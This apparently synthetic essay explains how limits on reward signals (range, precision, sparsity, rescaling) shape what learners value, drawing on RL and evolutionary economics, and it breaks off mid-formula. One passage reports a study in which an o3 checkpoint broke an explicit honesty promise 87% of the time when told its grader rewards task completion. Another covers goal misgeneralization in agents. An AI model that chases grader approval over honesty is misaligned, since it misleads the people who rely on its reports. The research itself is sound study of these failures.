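# How limits on a reward signal shape what a learner comes to value

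## Reward signals, learned values and the limits on what a signal can carry

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward and punishment. An animal, a person or a computer program tries something, gets a signal of how good or bad the outcome was, and becomes more likely to repeat what went well. *Reinforcement Learning* (Collins, 2024) traces the idea to animal experiments by Pavlov, whose dogs learned to associate a bell with food, and by Thorndike and Skinner, who used rewards alone to teach cats and pigeons to open boxes and play games. In 1972 Rescorla and Wagner wrote an equation for this kind of learning. Mathematicians worked out similar equations for machines, and in the 1990s neuroscientists found that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, follows much the same rule. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models, the programs behind chatbots.

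In all of these cases the learner receives a signal about the outcome, not the outcome's worth itself. The signal has a maximum and a minimum, is coarse or noisy, takes resources to produce, and may be long delayed. Whether these limits change what the learner comes to value depends on the limit and on what "valuing" means.

### From a meal to a choice

A newcomer to a town eats out every evening at one of two restaurants, the Anchor and the Bell. Each meal is an outcome, and its worth is what it does for her over the following hours and years, which she can't observe directly. She does sense taste, smell and fullness, which set off a response in her brain. That response is the *reward signal*, the number or neural response that indicates to a learner how good an outcome was. The *reward channel* is everything between the worth of the outcome and the signal. Here it is her tongue, her gut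 and many neurons. For a language model, it is the human judges or the scoring program that grades its answers.

She also carries a *learned value* for each restaurant, a stored estimate of how good it is. Suppose the Anchor stands at 5 and tonight's dinner there produces a signal of 8. The difference of 3 is the *reward prediction error*, the reward received minus the reward expected. The simplest learning rule moves the stored value V some fraction α of the way towards the new signal r:

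V ← V + α(r − V)

With α at 0.2, her stored value for the Anchor rises from 5 to 5.6. Over many evenings it settles near the average of the signals, which may differ from the average worth of the meals. Tomorrow she compares 5.6 with her figure for the Bell and chooses. She doesn't always have to pick the restaurant with the higher figure. Collins gives the example of someone who goes to a favourite restaurant 90% of the time and elsewhere the other 10%, which leaves room for finding a better one. When a choice affects later rewards, the learner estimates the sum of future rewards, usually giving later ones less weight.

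The standard mathematical model of this loop, the Markov decision process, assumes that the learner always sees the reward. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a version with a "monitor" between the environment and the learner. When the environment generates a reward, the monitor passes on either a number or a blank. The learner must still maximize the sum of the true rewards, including those it never saw. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models. It uses one function for the objective the developers have in mind and another for the *proxy* they use in its place, which is something that usually goes with what they want. Both functions range from −1 to 1. Training raises the average of the proxy, on the premise that the real objective will rise with it.

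### Three senses of "values"

"What the learner values" can mean its stored estimates (such as the 5.6 for the Anchor), the preferences its choices reveal, or the goals it pursues in situations unlike those it learned in. These three match for the diner on an ordinary evening, so they are easy to confuse.

An observer can identify a learner's revealed preferences without access to its inside. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defines a goal as a preference ordering over possible histories and over gambles between them. The paper starts from a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which makes four assumptions about the learner. It can compare any two options, its preferences never run in a circle, mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison doesn't change its preference, and for any option ranked between two others, some gamble between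 those two is exactly as good. Under these assumptions, each history can be assigned a number, its utility, so that the learner always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. The paper also covers the case where the preferences belong to a designer and the learner is a separate system, which is the usual situation in machine learning.

In an experiment with a video game, an agent's choices departed from its stored values. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, where the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, against a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent mostly ignored it and ran to the end. The agent had two parts, a "critic" that estimated values and an "actor" that chose moves. The critic's estimates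 peaked just in front of the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had followed the critic, it would have stopped there, but it kept moving right, through the wall, in all 114 cases in which it got that far.

The reward in CoinRun was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another agent with a correct reward, which it earned only for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. The agent trained alongside an expert partner and learned to follow the partner. The same could happen to the diner. If the good restaurants in her town all happen to have red awnings, her meals there won't determine whether she looks for good cooking or red awnings in the next town.

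A learner's goals in new situations can be quite orderly even though training never determined them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find a particular object in a maze, some of them on one object and then on another. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, 276 in all. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Values from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, where they brought no reward. These are toy mazes, but something similar appears in language models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model pursuing the intended goal and a model pursuing its grader's approval behave identically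 as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, they fine-tuned copies of a model on invented documents about what the grader rewards. A late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

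So even a perfect signal would not guarantee that the learner acquires the intended goals. We also cannot conclude that a limit on the signal changes what the learner will pursue elsewhere just from evidence that it distorts the learner's stored estimates.

### The limits

The first limit is *range*. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, argue that pleasure must have bounds because it depends on physical processes in the brain. They cite recordings in which neurons in pleasure centres at first respond roughly in proportion to electrical stimulation, then stop responding to further increases. In artificial systems, designers usually choose the bounds, like the −1 and 1 above.

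Signals also have finite *precision*. They may come in steps or be noisy, so that the same meal gets a 7 one night and an 8 the next. Range and precision together determine a channel's *capacity*, the most information it can carry per use, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most 1 bit. A whole-number score from 0 to 10 has eleven levels, so it carries at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, and noise reduces that amount.

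Reward signals also take resources to produce. A neural response uses energy, a scoring program uses computation, and a human judge has limited time. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a clinical trial in which the rewards are patient outcomes and measuring them requires expensive medical tests. In their model, the learner collects every reward but sees one only if it pays a fee. For a simple repeated choice among a few options, the best strategy is to pay for a while and then stop for good. After that, the learner's stored values no longer change, so any errors in them remain.

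The last limit is rarity. A *sparse reward* comes rarely, typically only when a whole task succeeds, while a *dense reward* comes often, for intermediate steps or partial success. A rare signal uses little of its channel's capacity. If a yes-or-no signal is "yes" once in a thousand tries, it carries about 0.01 bits per try on average, because the learner could nearly always guess it correctly.

Sparse rewards differ from unobserved rewards because the learner sees the zeros in a sparse task and can learn from them. Parisi and colleagues describe a corridor with a small coin near the start and a large one at the far end, where the learner sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which reduces its total reward. A learner that assumes the best about anything untested will never press the button. It rates both coins equally high and takes the near one, and since it sees no reward,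 it has no reason to revise either estimate. Adding frequent, informative penalties along the corridor does not help. Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the learner does, a case that *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) addresses.

### Four changes to a reward scale

A limited channel can stretch or shift the whole reward scale evenly, compress it, clip it, round it, or rescale it separately in each context. An even stretch or shift is harmless, with one exception.

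Suppose the diner's meals vary in worth from 0 to 100, but her signal only goes up to 10. If the channel divides everything by ten, a restaurant worth 60 becomes a 6 and one worth 40 becomes a 4. A restaurant equally likely to serve a 90 or a 10 averages 50 on the original scale and 5 on the new one, so it still ranks between the other two. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists multiplication by a positive number among the changes that don't alter the best course of action. Robson and Samuelson make the same point about evolution. If fitness is z, a utility of A + Bz leads to the same choices, and with a small enough B it fits into any range.

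A bounded signal leads to mistakes when small differences get lost. Restaurants worth 60 and 63 end up 0.3 apart on the diner's scale, so if she cannot reliably distinguish values within half a point of each other, she will sometimes choose the worse one. Robson and Samuelson include this limit in their model, in which a person can be sure only of coming within some small distance of the best available utility. Models that derive the best possible limited signal also start by assuming that the signal is bounded and that close values get confused. Noise in the signal from each meal averages out over many meals, but imprecision in comparing the stored values does not go away with experience.

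Adding a constant is harmless too if every course of action lasts equally long. Two extra points per meal over thirty meals is sixty points whichever restaurant she picks. But a constant can change what the learner should do if it can end the task early. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a grid in which each step gives −1 point until the learner reaches a goal. Reaching it in 5 steps gives −5, and wandering for 100 steps gives −100, so the learner should hurry. Adding 2 to every step changes the totals to +5 and +100, so the learner should now stay away from the goal. *DERAIL* (2020) reduces this to three states. The learner can go back and forth between two of them or exit to the third, and every reward is the same number. The learner should stay if that number is +1 and leave if it is −1. The theorem of Bowling and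 colleagues reflects this difference by allowing any constant to be added to the utility of whole histories, while allowing the rewards for single steps only to be multiplied by a positive constant.

This is a practical problem for channels that carry only comparisons. When a judge's choice between two equally long clips depends on the total reward in each, a constant added to every step cancels out, so whatever constant the learner reconstructs is arbitrary. Knox and colleagues found that, for this reason, the usual method did very badly in grid tasks that can end early unless they added a correction.

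Compression keeps outcomes in the same order but shrinks the differences between large rewards. A coin flip between rewards of 0 and 9 is worth 4.5 on average, which is more than a sure 4. If the signal is the square root of the reward, the flip is between 0 and 3, with an average of 1.5, and the sure reward becomes 2. The learner still ranks 9 above 4 and 4 above 0, but it now prefers the sure reward to the flip because it can average only the signals, not the outcomes behind them. Compression can also reverse preferences when no chance is involved. Four rewards of 1 add up to less than a single reward of 9, but their square roots add up to 4, while the square root of 9 is only 3.

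Compressing a reward signal even slightly can change which option looks best if the options are close in value. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a gamble gives an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10, and the alternative is a sure 0. The gamble is worth +0.5 on average, so it is worth taking. If the win is reduced to 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the sure 0 is better. A judge who ranks only the outcomes, with no noise, will put the win first, the 0 second and the loss last in both versions, so a learner can't tell from the ranking whether to gamble.

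Clipping replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit itself, and designers of game-playing agents have done this on purpose. If the diner's signal has a maximum of 10 and the channel does not shrink the scale to fit, meals worth 12 and 30 both register as 10, and she has no reason to prefer the better one. Clipping can also make a good gamble look worse than a sure thing. An even chance of 0 or 30 averages 15, which beats a sure 6, but after clipping it averages only 5. Rounding makes nearby values look equal, so 6.6 and 7.4 both become 7. This difference is easier to recover, because if the meals vary a little from night to night, the rounded scores will vary too, and their averages can still separate the two restaurants.

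Rescaling by context can reverse a preference as well as hide a difference. Suppose the canteens near the station are worth 20 and 40 and the restaurants by the harbour are worth 60 and 90. With *range adaptation*, the channel scores each meal by where it falls between the worst and the best in its own district, so the better canteen gets 1 and the worse harbour restaurant gets 0. As long as the diner chooses within one district, she chooses correctly and sees no sign of a problem. But if she has to choose between the better canteen and the worse harbour restaurant, and goes by her stored values, she will take the 40 over the 60. Psychologists use this kind of choice as a *transfer test*, in which options learned about in separate contexts are offered against each other for the first time.

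Contexts can also change over time. People who consider moving to California expect to be much happier there, but Californians are no happier than anyone else. In Robson and Samuelson's model, the utility that guides later choices depends on how earlier ones turned out, so the same total fitness can bring different amounts of satisfaction. Someone who foresaw this adjustment might make worse early decisions. Selection therefore favours people who do not foresee it and who choose by a "decision utility" that differs from the "experienced utility" they later get.

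## Theory: the best reward signal when its range and precision are limited

The model behind the California example, by Robson and Samuelson, belongs to a small line of work in economics that treats the reward signal as a design problem. The economists look for the signal that would lead an animal to the best choices among options of varying worth, given that the signal has a top and a bottom and the animal can't tell close values of it apart. They call the signal "utility" or "happiness", and they write as if evolution were an engineer who picks it. In these models, the best signal is usually steep where the animal most needs to tell outcomes apart and flat elsewhere, rather than a scaled-down copy of their worth. Its shape depends on which outcomes are common, so the best signal changes when those do.

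### Steps at equal shares

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, compares perception to a voltmeter. Someone who measures an unknown voltage must first guess its range. The needle doesn't move if the range is set too high, and jumps to the top of the dial if it is set too low. A more sensitive meter costs more, and Robson suggests that finer perception likewise takes more biological resources.

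In the simplest version of the model, an animal chooses between two options whose rewards come independently from the same distribution. F(x) is the share of rewards that fall below x. The animal perceives only whether each reward lies above or below a threshold c. If one lies above and the other below, it chooses correctly. If both lie on the same side, it picks at random and is wrong half the time. Its error rate is therefore

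½F(c)² + ½(1 − F(c))²

The error rate is smallest when F(c) = ½, so the best threshold is the median, the value that half of all rewards fall below. It is then 1/4, compared with 1/2 for random guessing.

With N thresholds, the signal has N + 1 levels. The animal errs only when both rewards land on the same level, so its error rate is half the sum of the squared shares of rewards on each level. Because the shares add up to 1, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. The best thresholds are therefore the quantiles that divide the rewards into N + 1 equally common groups. Robson and Robalino (2025) calculate in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* that the error rate is then 1/(2(N + 1)).

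Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and the animal has three thresholds, which go at 25, 50 and 75. Two rewards share a level one time in four. The animal then picks at random and is wrong half the time, so its overall error rate is 1/8. Two rewards from the same 25-point band differ by only about 8 points on average, so the animal loses about 1 point per choice compared with perfect perception. If it guessed every time, it would lose nearly 17.

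Four levels carry the most information, 2 bits per reward, when they are equally common. Arranging a limited signal to carry as much useful information as possible is called *efficient coding*. An extra bit doubles the number of levels. For evenly spread rewards, that halves the error rate and cuts the average loss to a quarter.

As the number of steps grows, the signal for a reward approaches its percentile rank, which is F on a scale from 0 to 1. A reward of 60 produces a signal of 0.6 if rewards range evenly from 0 to 100, and 0.2 if they range evenly from 50 to 100. Robson points out that the signal stays relative even when fine discrimination requires so few resources that errors disappear. So an animal that always picks the better of two options may still have no absolute scale of value.

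### Counting mistakes and weighing them

Robson's criterion counts errors, so it treats confusing 60 with 61 as just as bad as confusing 10 with 40. Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, instead looked for the signal that maximizes expected fitness, which in this model is the average reward the animal ends up with. That signal rises most steeply where choices are frequent and mistakes lose a lot of reward. Let f(x) be the density of rewards around x. When the signal has many steps, their density is proportional to f under Robson's criterion and to f to the power 2/3 under Netzer's.

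A single narrow gap between two thresholds shows why the results differ. If the gap has width w and the density of rewards there is f, both rewards fall into it with a probability of about (fw)², and half of those choices are wrong. The gap therefore adds f²w²/2 to the error rate. Each wrong choice loses w/3 of reward on average, so the gap adds f²w³/6 to lost reward. Because of the extra factor of w, widening a gap increases lost reward faster than it increases errors. With a fixed number of thresholds, errors are fewest when gap width is proportional to 1/f, and lost reward is smallest when it is proportional to 1/f^(2/3). If rewards are 8 times as common around 80 as around 20, minimizing errors requires 8 times as many thresholds around 80, while the fitness criterion, which minimizes lost reward, requires only 4 times as many.

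The fitness criterion puts a single threshold at the mean instead of the median. If rewards are concentrated near the top of the range, with F(x) = (x/100)⁵, only about 3% fall below 50, the median is 87 and the mean is 83. For these rewards and many steps, a formula in Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2022), *Adaptive Cardinal Utility*, implies that fitness spacing loses about half as much reward as error spacing. But both losses are small with that many steps, and *Adaptive Cardinal Utility* suggests that the gain might not justify the more complicated mechanism.

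Either spacing can be ideal for comparing single outcomes and still mislead a learner that averages its signals. In Robson's model, the animal compares two definite rewards, so only their order matters. Averages also depend on the shape of the curve, as with the square-root signal earlier. With the top-heavy rewards above and a signal equal to F, an even chance of 0 or 100 produces an average signal of 0.5, while a sure 80 produces 0.33. The learner would prefer the gamble, even though it is worth only 50 on average. It would make the same mistake under Netzer's spacing.

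### One step at the attainable level

Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, model a hunter-gatherer who decides where to look for fruit. Luck also affects how much she finds. Her happiness V depends on the amount y that she finds and must lie between 0 and 1. She judges each action by the average happiness it produces, but she can't rank two actions whose averages differ by ε or less. She picks at random among the actions she can't distinguish from the best one.

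To find the best V, Rayo and Becker give every action an efficiency φ, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The amount of fruit, y, is the average for that efficiency plus noise whose distribution has a single peak, such as a bell curve. If V rises with y, more efficient actions produce more happiness on average, so the actions she confuses with the best one are those with efficiencies from some minimum, φ*, up to 1. The best V makes φ* as high as possible.

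At φ*, average happiness is exactly ε below the average for the best action, φ = 1. If another function within the same bounds made this gap larger than ε, the learner would notice that φ* was worse than the best action, and would also reject some actions slightly better than φ*. The original function would then not have been the best. So the best V must make the gap in average happiness between φ = 1 and φ* as large as the bounds permit.

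That difference is

∫ V(y) [f(y|1) − f(y|φ*)] dy

where f(y|φ) is the probability density of finding y with an action of efficiency φ. Wherever the bracket is positive, raising V increases the integral, so V should be 1. Wherever it is negative, V should be 0. Two bell curves of the same shape cross only once. Below the crossing the worse action is the likelier source of the fruit, and above it the best action is. V is therefore 0 up to the crossing and 1 beyond it, a single step. As ε shrinks, φ* approaches 1, the two curves slide together, and the step moves to the average amount that the best action yields.

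The advantage over a straight line can be large. Say one spot yields 10 kilos of fruit on average and another 8, each with a standard deviation of 2. If happiness rises in a straight line from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 20 kilos, her average happiness is 0.5 at the first spot and 0.4 at the second, a difference of 0.1. If happiness jumps from 0 to 1 at 9 kilos, she is happy after 69% of trips to the first spot and 31% of trips to the second, a difference of 0.38. If she can't notice differences below 0.2, only the step lets her tell which spot is better.

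Although the signal takes only two values, a learner that stored these averages would rank the two spots correctly, because luck puts some outcomes above the step and others below it. But spots that yield 30 and 40 kilos would both have a stored value of almost exactly 1, because the step only distinguishes between spots whose yields are close to it.

Robson's animal needs many steps because it may have to compare rewards anywhere in the range, while Rayo and Becker's needs only one because the designer knows what the best action can achieve. Robson and Samuelson consider a case in between, in which the animal can see whether the harvest has been good or bad but the designer can't. If there are K possible conditions and they are far enough apart, the best signal has K steps. In a version they solve in full, the height of each step is proportional to the square root of the probability of its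 condition, so a condition four times as likely gets a step twice as high.

The attainable level also changes over time. If conditions persist from one day to the next, yesterday's haul is the best forecast of today's, so the step should sit at yesterday's haul. The hunter-gatherer is happy only if she matches or beats it. When her neighbours share the same weather, their results help to separate her effort from her luck. Rayo and Becker show that the step should then sit at her own previous result plus the change in her neighbours' average, so a neighbour who has always been richer bothers her less than one who has just become richer. Her average happiness is the same in every period, however much fruit she finds.

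### When the scale moves between choice and outcome

A moving step creates a difficulty when one choice affects the next. Robson and Samuelson analyse two choices in a row, where only the total result counts. Before the first choice, the best signal has its step at the total the animal can expect if it chooses well both times. After the first result, that step is usually in the wrong place for the second choice. It should move to the first result plus the highest average result the second choice can give.

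For instance, if the best choice in each period yields 50 on average, the step starts at 100. If the first period happens to yield 70, the step moves to 120. A second result of 40 then makes a total of 110, which produces the bottom signal, although the animal would have expected the top signal for that total beforehand. If the first period yields 30, the step moves down to 80, and a second result of 60 produces the top signal for a total of only 90. For a given total, the signal is lower on average when expectations are higher.

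Robson and Samuelson also explain why an animal that foresaw this adjustment could choose worse. In their simplest case, the step moves to match whatever the first choice achieved, so the animal has an even chance of ending up above it whether its first choice was good or bad. If it cared only about the final signal, it would have no reason to choose well the first time. In one version of their example, an investment of x costs 2x² in total and later returns 2x. The best investment is ½, for a net gain of ½. The foresighted animal ignores the cost, because the adjustment will cancel it, and invests 1, for a net gain of 0.

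Many reinforcement learners estimate the value of an early choice from the rewards that follow it. If such a learner has only the later, rescaled signals, it faces the same problem as the foresighted animal. Robson and Samuelson's animal avoids this problem because it makes its first choice using an inherited value for total outcomes, which a learner starting from scratch does not have.

### A rule for moving the steps

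In most of these models, the designer knows the distribution of rewards. Robson and colleagues asked how an animal could adjust its own thresholds without knowing that distribution. In their rule, whenever a reward lands between two thresholds, both thresholds move one small step towards each other. The two ends of the scale stay fixed.

Each threshold thus moves down when a reward lands in the gap just below it and up when one lands in the gap just above. It stops drifting when the two are equally likely. When this holds for every threshold, each gap contains the same share of rewards, which minimizes errors. The animal needs to know only which gap a reward fell into. Robson and colleagues prove that, for any fixed, continuous distribution on the range, the thresholds settle at its quantiles as the notches become very small. With two thresholds, this is the only rule in a class of similarly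 simple ones that leads to the best choices in the long run.

The fitness criterion needs a slightly more complicated rule, because knowing on which side of a threshold the rewards fall is enough to find a median but not a mean. Under this rule, each threshold moves with a probability equal to the square root of the width of the gap the reward lands in, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A reward is therefore more likely to shrink the gap it lands in if that gap is wide. The result is approximately optimal when there are many thresholds.

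Larger notches make the adjustment faster but less precise. Robson and colleagues argue that the notches should be larger where circumstances change often. They suggest this fits with people taking years to get used to a new place to live but adapting much faster to the stakes in a poker game.

They also simulated the simple rule with nine thresholds. Rewards were spread evenly from 0 to 1 for 20,000 rounds, then skewed heavily towards 1 for another 80,000. A reward near 0.5 produced a signal of about 0.5 at first, and later the lowest possible signal. The average signal jumped when the rewards improved, then sank back to its old level, a return that psychologists call the *hedonic treadmill*. The return is complete under the simple rule because the average percentile rank is always one half. Under the fitness rule it can be partial, or it can overshoot, so that the average signal ends up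 higher after rewards get worse across the board. In these models, a learner's average signal is therefore a poor measure of how well it is doing. Robson and colleagues raise the same concern about using average happiness to judge how well a country is doing.

The thresholds also lag behind any steady trend. Rewards that keep rising tend to produce higher signals than the same rewards would in a stable world, and rewards that keep falling tend to produce lower ones. A rising series can therefore produce a higher average signal than a falling series with better rewards. Robson and Robalino suggest this partly explains why pay rises with years of service even for intercity bus drivers, who have little room to improve at the job. Economists have other explanations for rising pay, such as firms wanting to keep workers they have trained. Robson and Robalino also consider the evidence for this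 kind of adaptation less clear for people's reported happiness than for the signals behind their choices.

### A remembered 60 against an 80

In the earlier example, rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with thresholds at 25, 50 and 75. The four levels of the signal are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An option that gives a reward of 60 produces the third level, so the learner stores 2/3 for it.

The rewards then move to between 75 and 100. At first they all fall on the top level, so the learner can only guess, and its error rate is 1/2. Once the thresholds have moved to 81.25, 87.5 and 93.75, the error rate returns to 1/8. An option with a reward of 80 now falls on the lowest level, so the learner stores 0 for it. If the learner later uses its stored values to choose between this option and the earlier one with a reward of 60, it picks the 60. A newly learned option with a reward of 90 has the same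 stored value as the 60.

This reversal requires memory, which the threshold models leave out. In those models, the animal perceives both options at the moment of choice, through the same thresholds. On the new scale, 60 and 80 both fall on the lowest level, so the animal would pick at random and be wrong half the time, whereas a learner that relies on stored signals from two different scales is wrong every time.

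More experience only partly corrects the mistake. Each time the learner chooses the 60, it now receives a signal of 0. With the learning rule from the diner's example and α at 0.2, the stored value falls from 0.67 to about 0.07 after ten more tries. It approaches the value stored for the 80 but never drops below it, so the learner ends up unable to tell the options apart and never learns that the 80 is better. In a transfer test without feedback, even this partial correction doesn't happen.

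The change of scale can also take a long time. The three thresholds have to rise by a total of 112.5 points. A reward that lands between two thresholds moves one up and the other down, so the total rises only when a reward lands above the highest threshold, and then by one notch. With notches of 1 point, the change takes at least 113 rewards, or about four months for someone who eats out once a day. With notches of 0.05 points, which correspond to those in the simulation, it takes at least 2,250 rewards, or about six years. Until the change is complete, the same meal produces different signals at different times, so stored values can come from many slightly different scales.

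### Is evolution a designer?

None of these economists believes that evolution literally solves an optimization problem. Robson and colleagues leave out genetics and assume that natural selection has already arrived at the best available rule, an approach biologists call the "phenotypic gambit". Rayo and Becker point out that selection can get stuck at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, although this can't happen in the cases they analyse. They also stress that any such adaptation would have been to hunter-gatherer life. The designer in these models rewards food and similar goods because offspring are too few to learn from.

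Vromen argues in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* that Robson's evolutionary scenarios ignore useful ideas and distinctions from other work on evolution, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. This is a serious objection to treating the models as accounts of how humans evolved. It is a weaker objection to the mathematics, which applies to any process that reduces the same errors under the same limits, including an engineer's deliberate choice of reward signal. But the mathematics can't establish that brains contain such signals, which requires recordings from neurons.

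The rule for moving the thresholds is also only one possibility. Robson and Robalino argue only that a simple mechanism can get close to the best thresholds, and they expect that many others could too. They do not claim that their rule is the best way to learn. An animal that knew its rewards always came from a particular family of distributions, for example, could exploit that knowledge.

### How firm are the limits?

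The models so far fix the number of steps, or the smallest noticeable difference, in advance. Robson also lets the designer add thresholds, subject to a penalty, so we can ask what adaptation saves. In the example of the 60 and the 80, a signal with 16 equal levels between 0 and 100 would have thresholds at every multiple of 6.25, including 81.25, 87.5 and 93.75. This fixed signal would distinguish rewards between 75 and 100 as well as the adapted signal does, and it would always rank 80 above 60. It needs 4 bits per reward instead of 2, so adaptation saves 2 bits in this case but requires a scale that changes.

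If extra bits are easy to add, a designer should use the fixed scale. However, the adaptive scale saves more bits as situations become more varied. For 25-point ranges that could lie anywhere between 0 and 10,000, a fixed scale of the same fineness would need 1,600 levels, or nearly 11 bits, while the adaptive scale would still need 2 bits.

Rayo and Becker's single-step result depends on a different assumption, that happiness carries no penalty up to a hard limit. In an appendix, they replace the limit with a penalty proportional to the nth power of the distance from a resting level of happiness. With bell-curve noise and n = 2, the best signal is a straight line. For larger n, it is an S-shaped curve that is steepest around the attainable level, and it approaches a single step only as n becomes very large. So limits on a signal do not always make an abrupt jump between low and high happiness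 optimal.

### Storing the scale with the value

A learner could avoid the reversal by remembering which scale each value came from. A reward at the third level of a scale with thresholds at 25, 50 and 75 is between 50 and 75, so the learner can estimate it at about 62.5. A reward at the lowest level of a scale that runs from 75 to 100, with its first threshold at 81.25, is about 78. Using these estimates, the learner would rank the second reward, the 80, above the first.

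Robson and Robalino describe a related model, by Netzer, Robson, Steiner and Kocourek, in which the signal is smooth but noisy. A person who correctly understands how the possible outcomes are related, and has observed each many times, draws the right conclusions from the distorted signals and chooses well. The distortion affects choices when the person misunderstands the situation, for example by treating two different outcomes as one. The learner in the example makes a similar mistake when it treats signals from two scales as coming from one.

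This takes only a little extra memory, to store a label for each value and the thresholds for each scale. An animal that follows the fitness version of the threshold rule must already have some of this information, since that rule uses the widths of the gaps. Whether the part of the animal that makes choices can access it is an empirical question.

How much a stored scale helps also depends on where the limit lies. In Robson's model, the limit is on perceiving each reward, so a learner can still compare 62.5 with 78 after calculating them. In Rayo and Becker's model, the limit is on comparing averages. If the learner has to fit the converted values back into a range from 0 to 1, they become 0.625 and 0.78. A learner that can't notice differences below 0.2 will then pick at random. Storing the scale would prevent the reversal, but the learner would again be unable to distinguish close values,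 which is the problem adaptation was meant to solve.

Knowing about the scale can lead a learner to make worse choices if its aim is the signal itself. Robson and Samuelson's foresighted animal overinvests for this reason. Rayo and Becker describe an animal whose standard depends on its own past results. It may gain by holding back today to lower tomorrow's standard, provided that past results and future happiness both carry enough weight. Holding back gains it nothing if the standard depends instead on what it could have achieved. A learner has no reason to overinvest or hold back if it uses its knowledge of the scale to work out what the outcomes were worth and chooses on that basis.

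## Theory: what a learner comes to value when rewards are rare

The hunter-gatherer in the bounded utility models gets her reward signal from fruit rather than offspring because births are too rare to learn from. A machine that rarely succeeds at its task has the same problem, and its designer can reward steps along the way. These rewards can make learning possible, but the learner may then pursue the steps and neglect the goal.

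### Too few births to learn from

Robson and Robalino imagine an animal with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B has the reverse odds, so A averages 5/3 offspring and B 4/3. The animal tries each option once and then commits to the one that produced more offspring. If they tie, it picks at random.

A does better with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, B does better with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and they tie with probability 4/9. The animal commits to B when B does better and in half of the ties, so the probability is 1/9 + 2/9 = 1/3.

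More tries reduce the error, but slowly:

| Tries of each option | Chance of committing to B | Average offspring during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 3 |
| 2 | 26% | 6 |
| 3 | 21% | 9 |
| 5 | 14% | 15 |
| 10 | 6.5% | 30 |

In a stable population, a couple has two surviving offspring on average, so an animal dies long before it can learn much from this reward. Trying each option once provides only about 0.15 bits of the 1 bit of information needed to determine which is better.

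An animal born with a taste for A makes no such mistakes. It averages 1.67 offspring, while an animal that experiments averages 1.56 after committing. If each generation makes this choice once, the group born with the taste grows about 7% faster per generation than the group that experiments. If the two groups start out equal, the first is about twice as large after ten generations. An inherited taste reflects the births of many ancestors, even though each ancestor had too few offspring to learn from.

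Inheritance can't tell an animal where the food is this week, so it also has to learn. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask which utility function makes the best use of both kinds of information. In their model, fitness y depends on an action x and on an uncertain state of the world. Ancestral experience provides one clue about that state, s, and the individual observes another, t. She doesn't know s, but her utility function can depend on it. Rayo and Robson prove that, under certain conditions, a utility of the form

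U = y + α(x, s)

leads her to the action that would be best for someone who knew both clues. The term α is a taste for the action itself, on top of its effect on fitness.

Suppose she has to decide how much fat to eat. Ancestral evidence indicates that 60 units is best, her own observations indicate 40, and the ancestral evidence is three times as precise. The best estimate from both is 55. If fitness falls with the square of the distance from the right amount, their formula gives her a utility function that subtracts both that squared distance and three times the squared distance from 60. She expects the right amount to be 40, but this utility function leads her to eat 55.

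Her taste for food gets stronger as her own evidence gets less precise, as it does when births are rare. If she knew everything that ancestral experience could tell her, she could care about offspring alone and choose just as well. Since she doesn't, she values food for its own sake and would give up some expected offspring to get more of it. Rayo and Robson point to the period when incomes rose and birth rates fell as evidence that people do make such sacrifices. Other factors, such as lower child mortality and better contraception, could also explain the fall.

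### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, pose the same problem for machines. They start with an agent A, a set R of reward functions it could learn from, a distribution P of environments it might face, and a fitness function F that scores its whole life by the designer's standard. In the *optimal reward problem*, the designer looks for

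r* = argmax over r in R of E[F(h)]

Here h is the history that results when A learns from r in an environment drawn from P, and E is the average over environments and chance events. The agent tries to maximize r, and only the designer's search uses F. Because R includes a reward that measures fitness, the best reward in R never does worse than that one, and it does better if it can compensate for some limitation of the agent.

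In one experiment, a simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps on a 3-by-3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from that square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten.

The bird counts what has followed each action in each situation and plans from these counts. But it assumes that what it observes now is all it needs to know, so it can't take into account that it has just found a corridor empty. As a result, it expects worms where it has eaten them before.

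Singh and colleagues gave it rewards of the form

β₁ × (1 after eating, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

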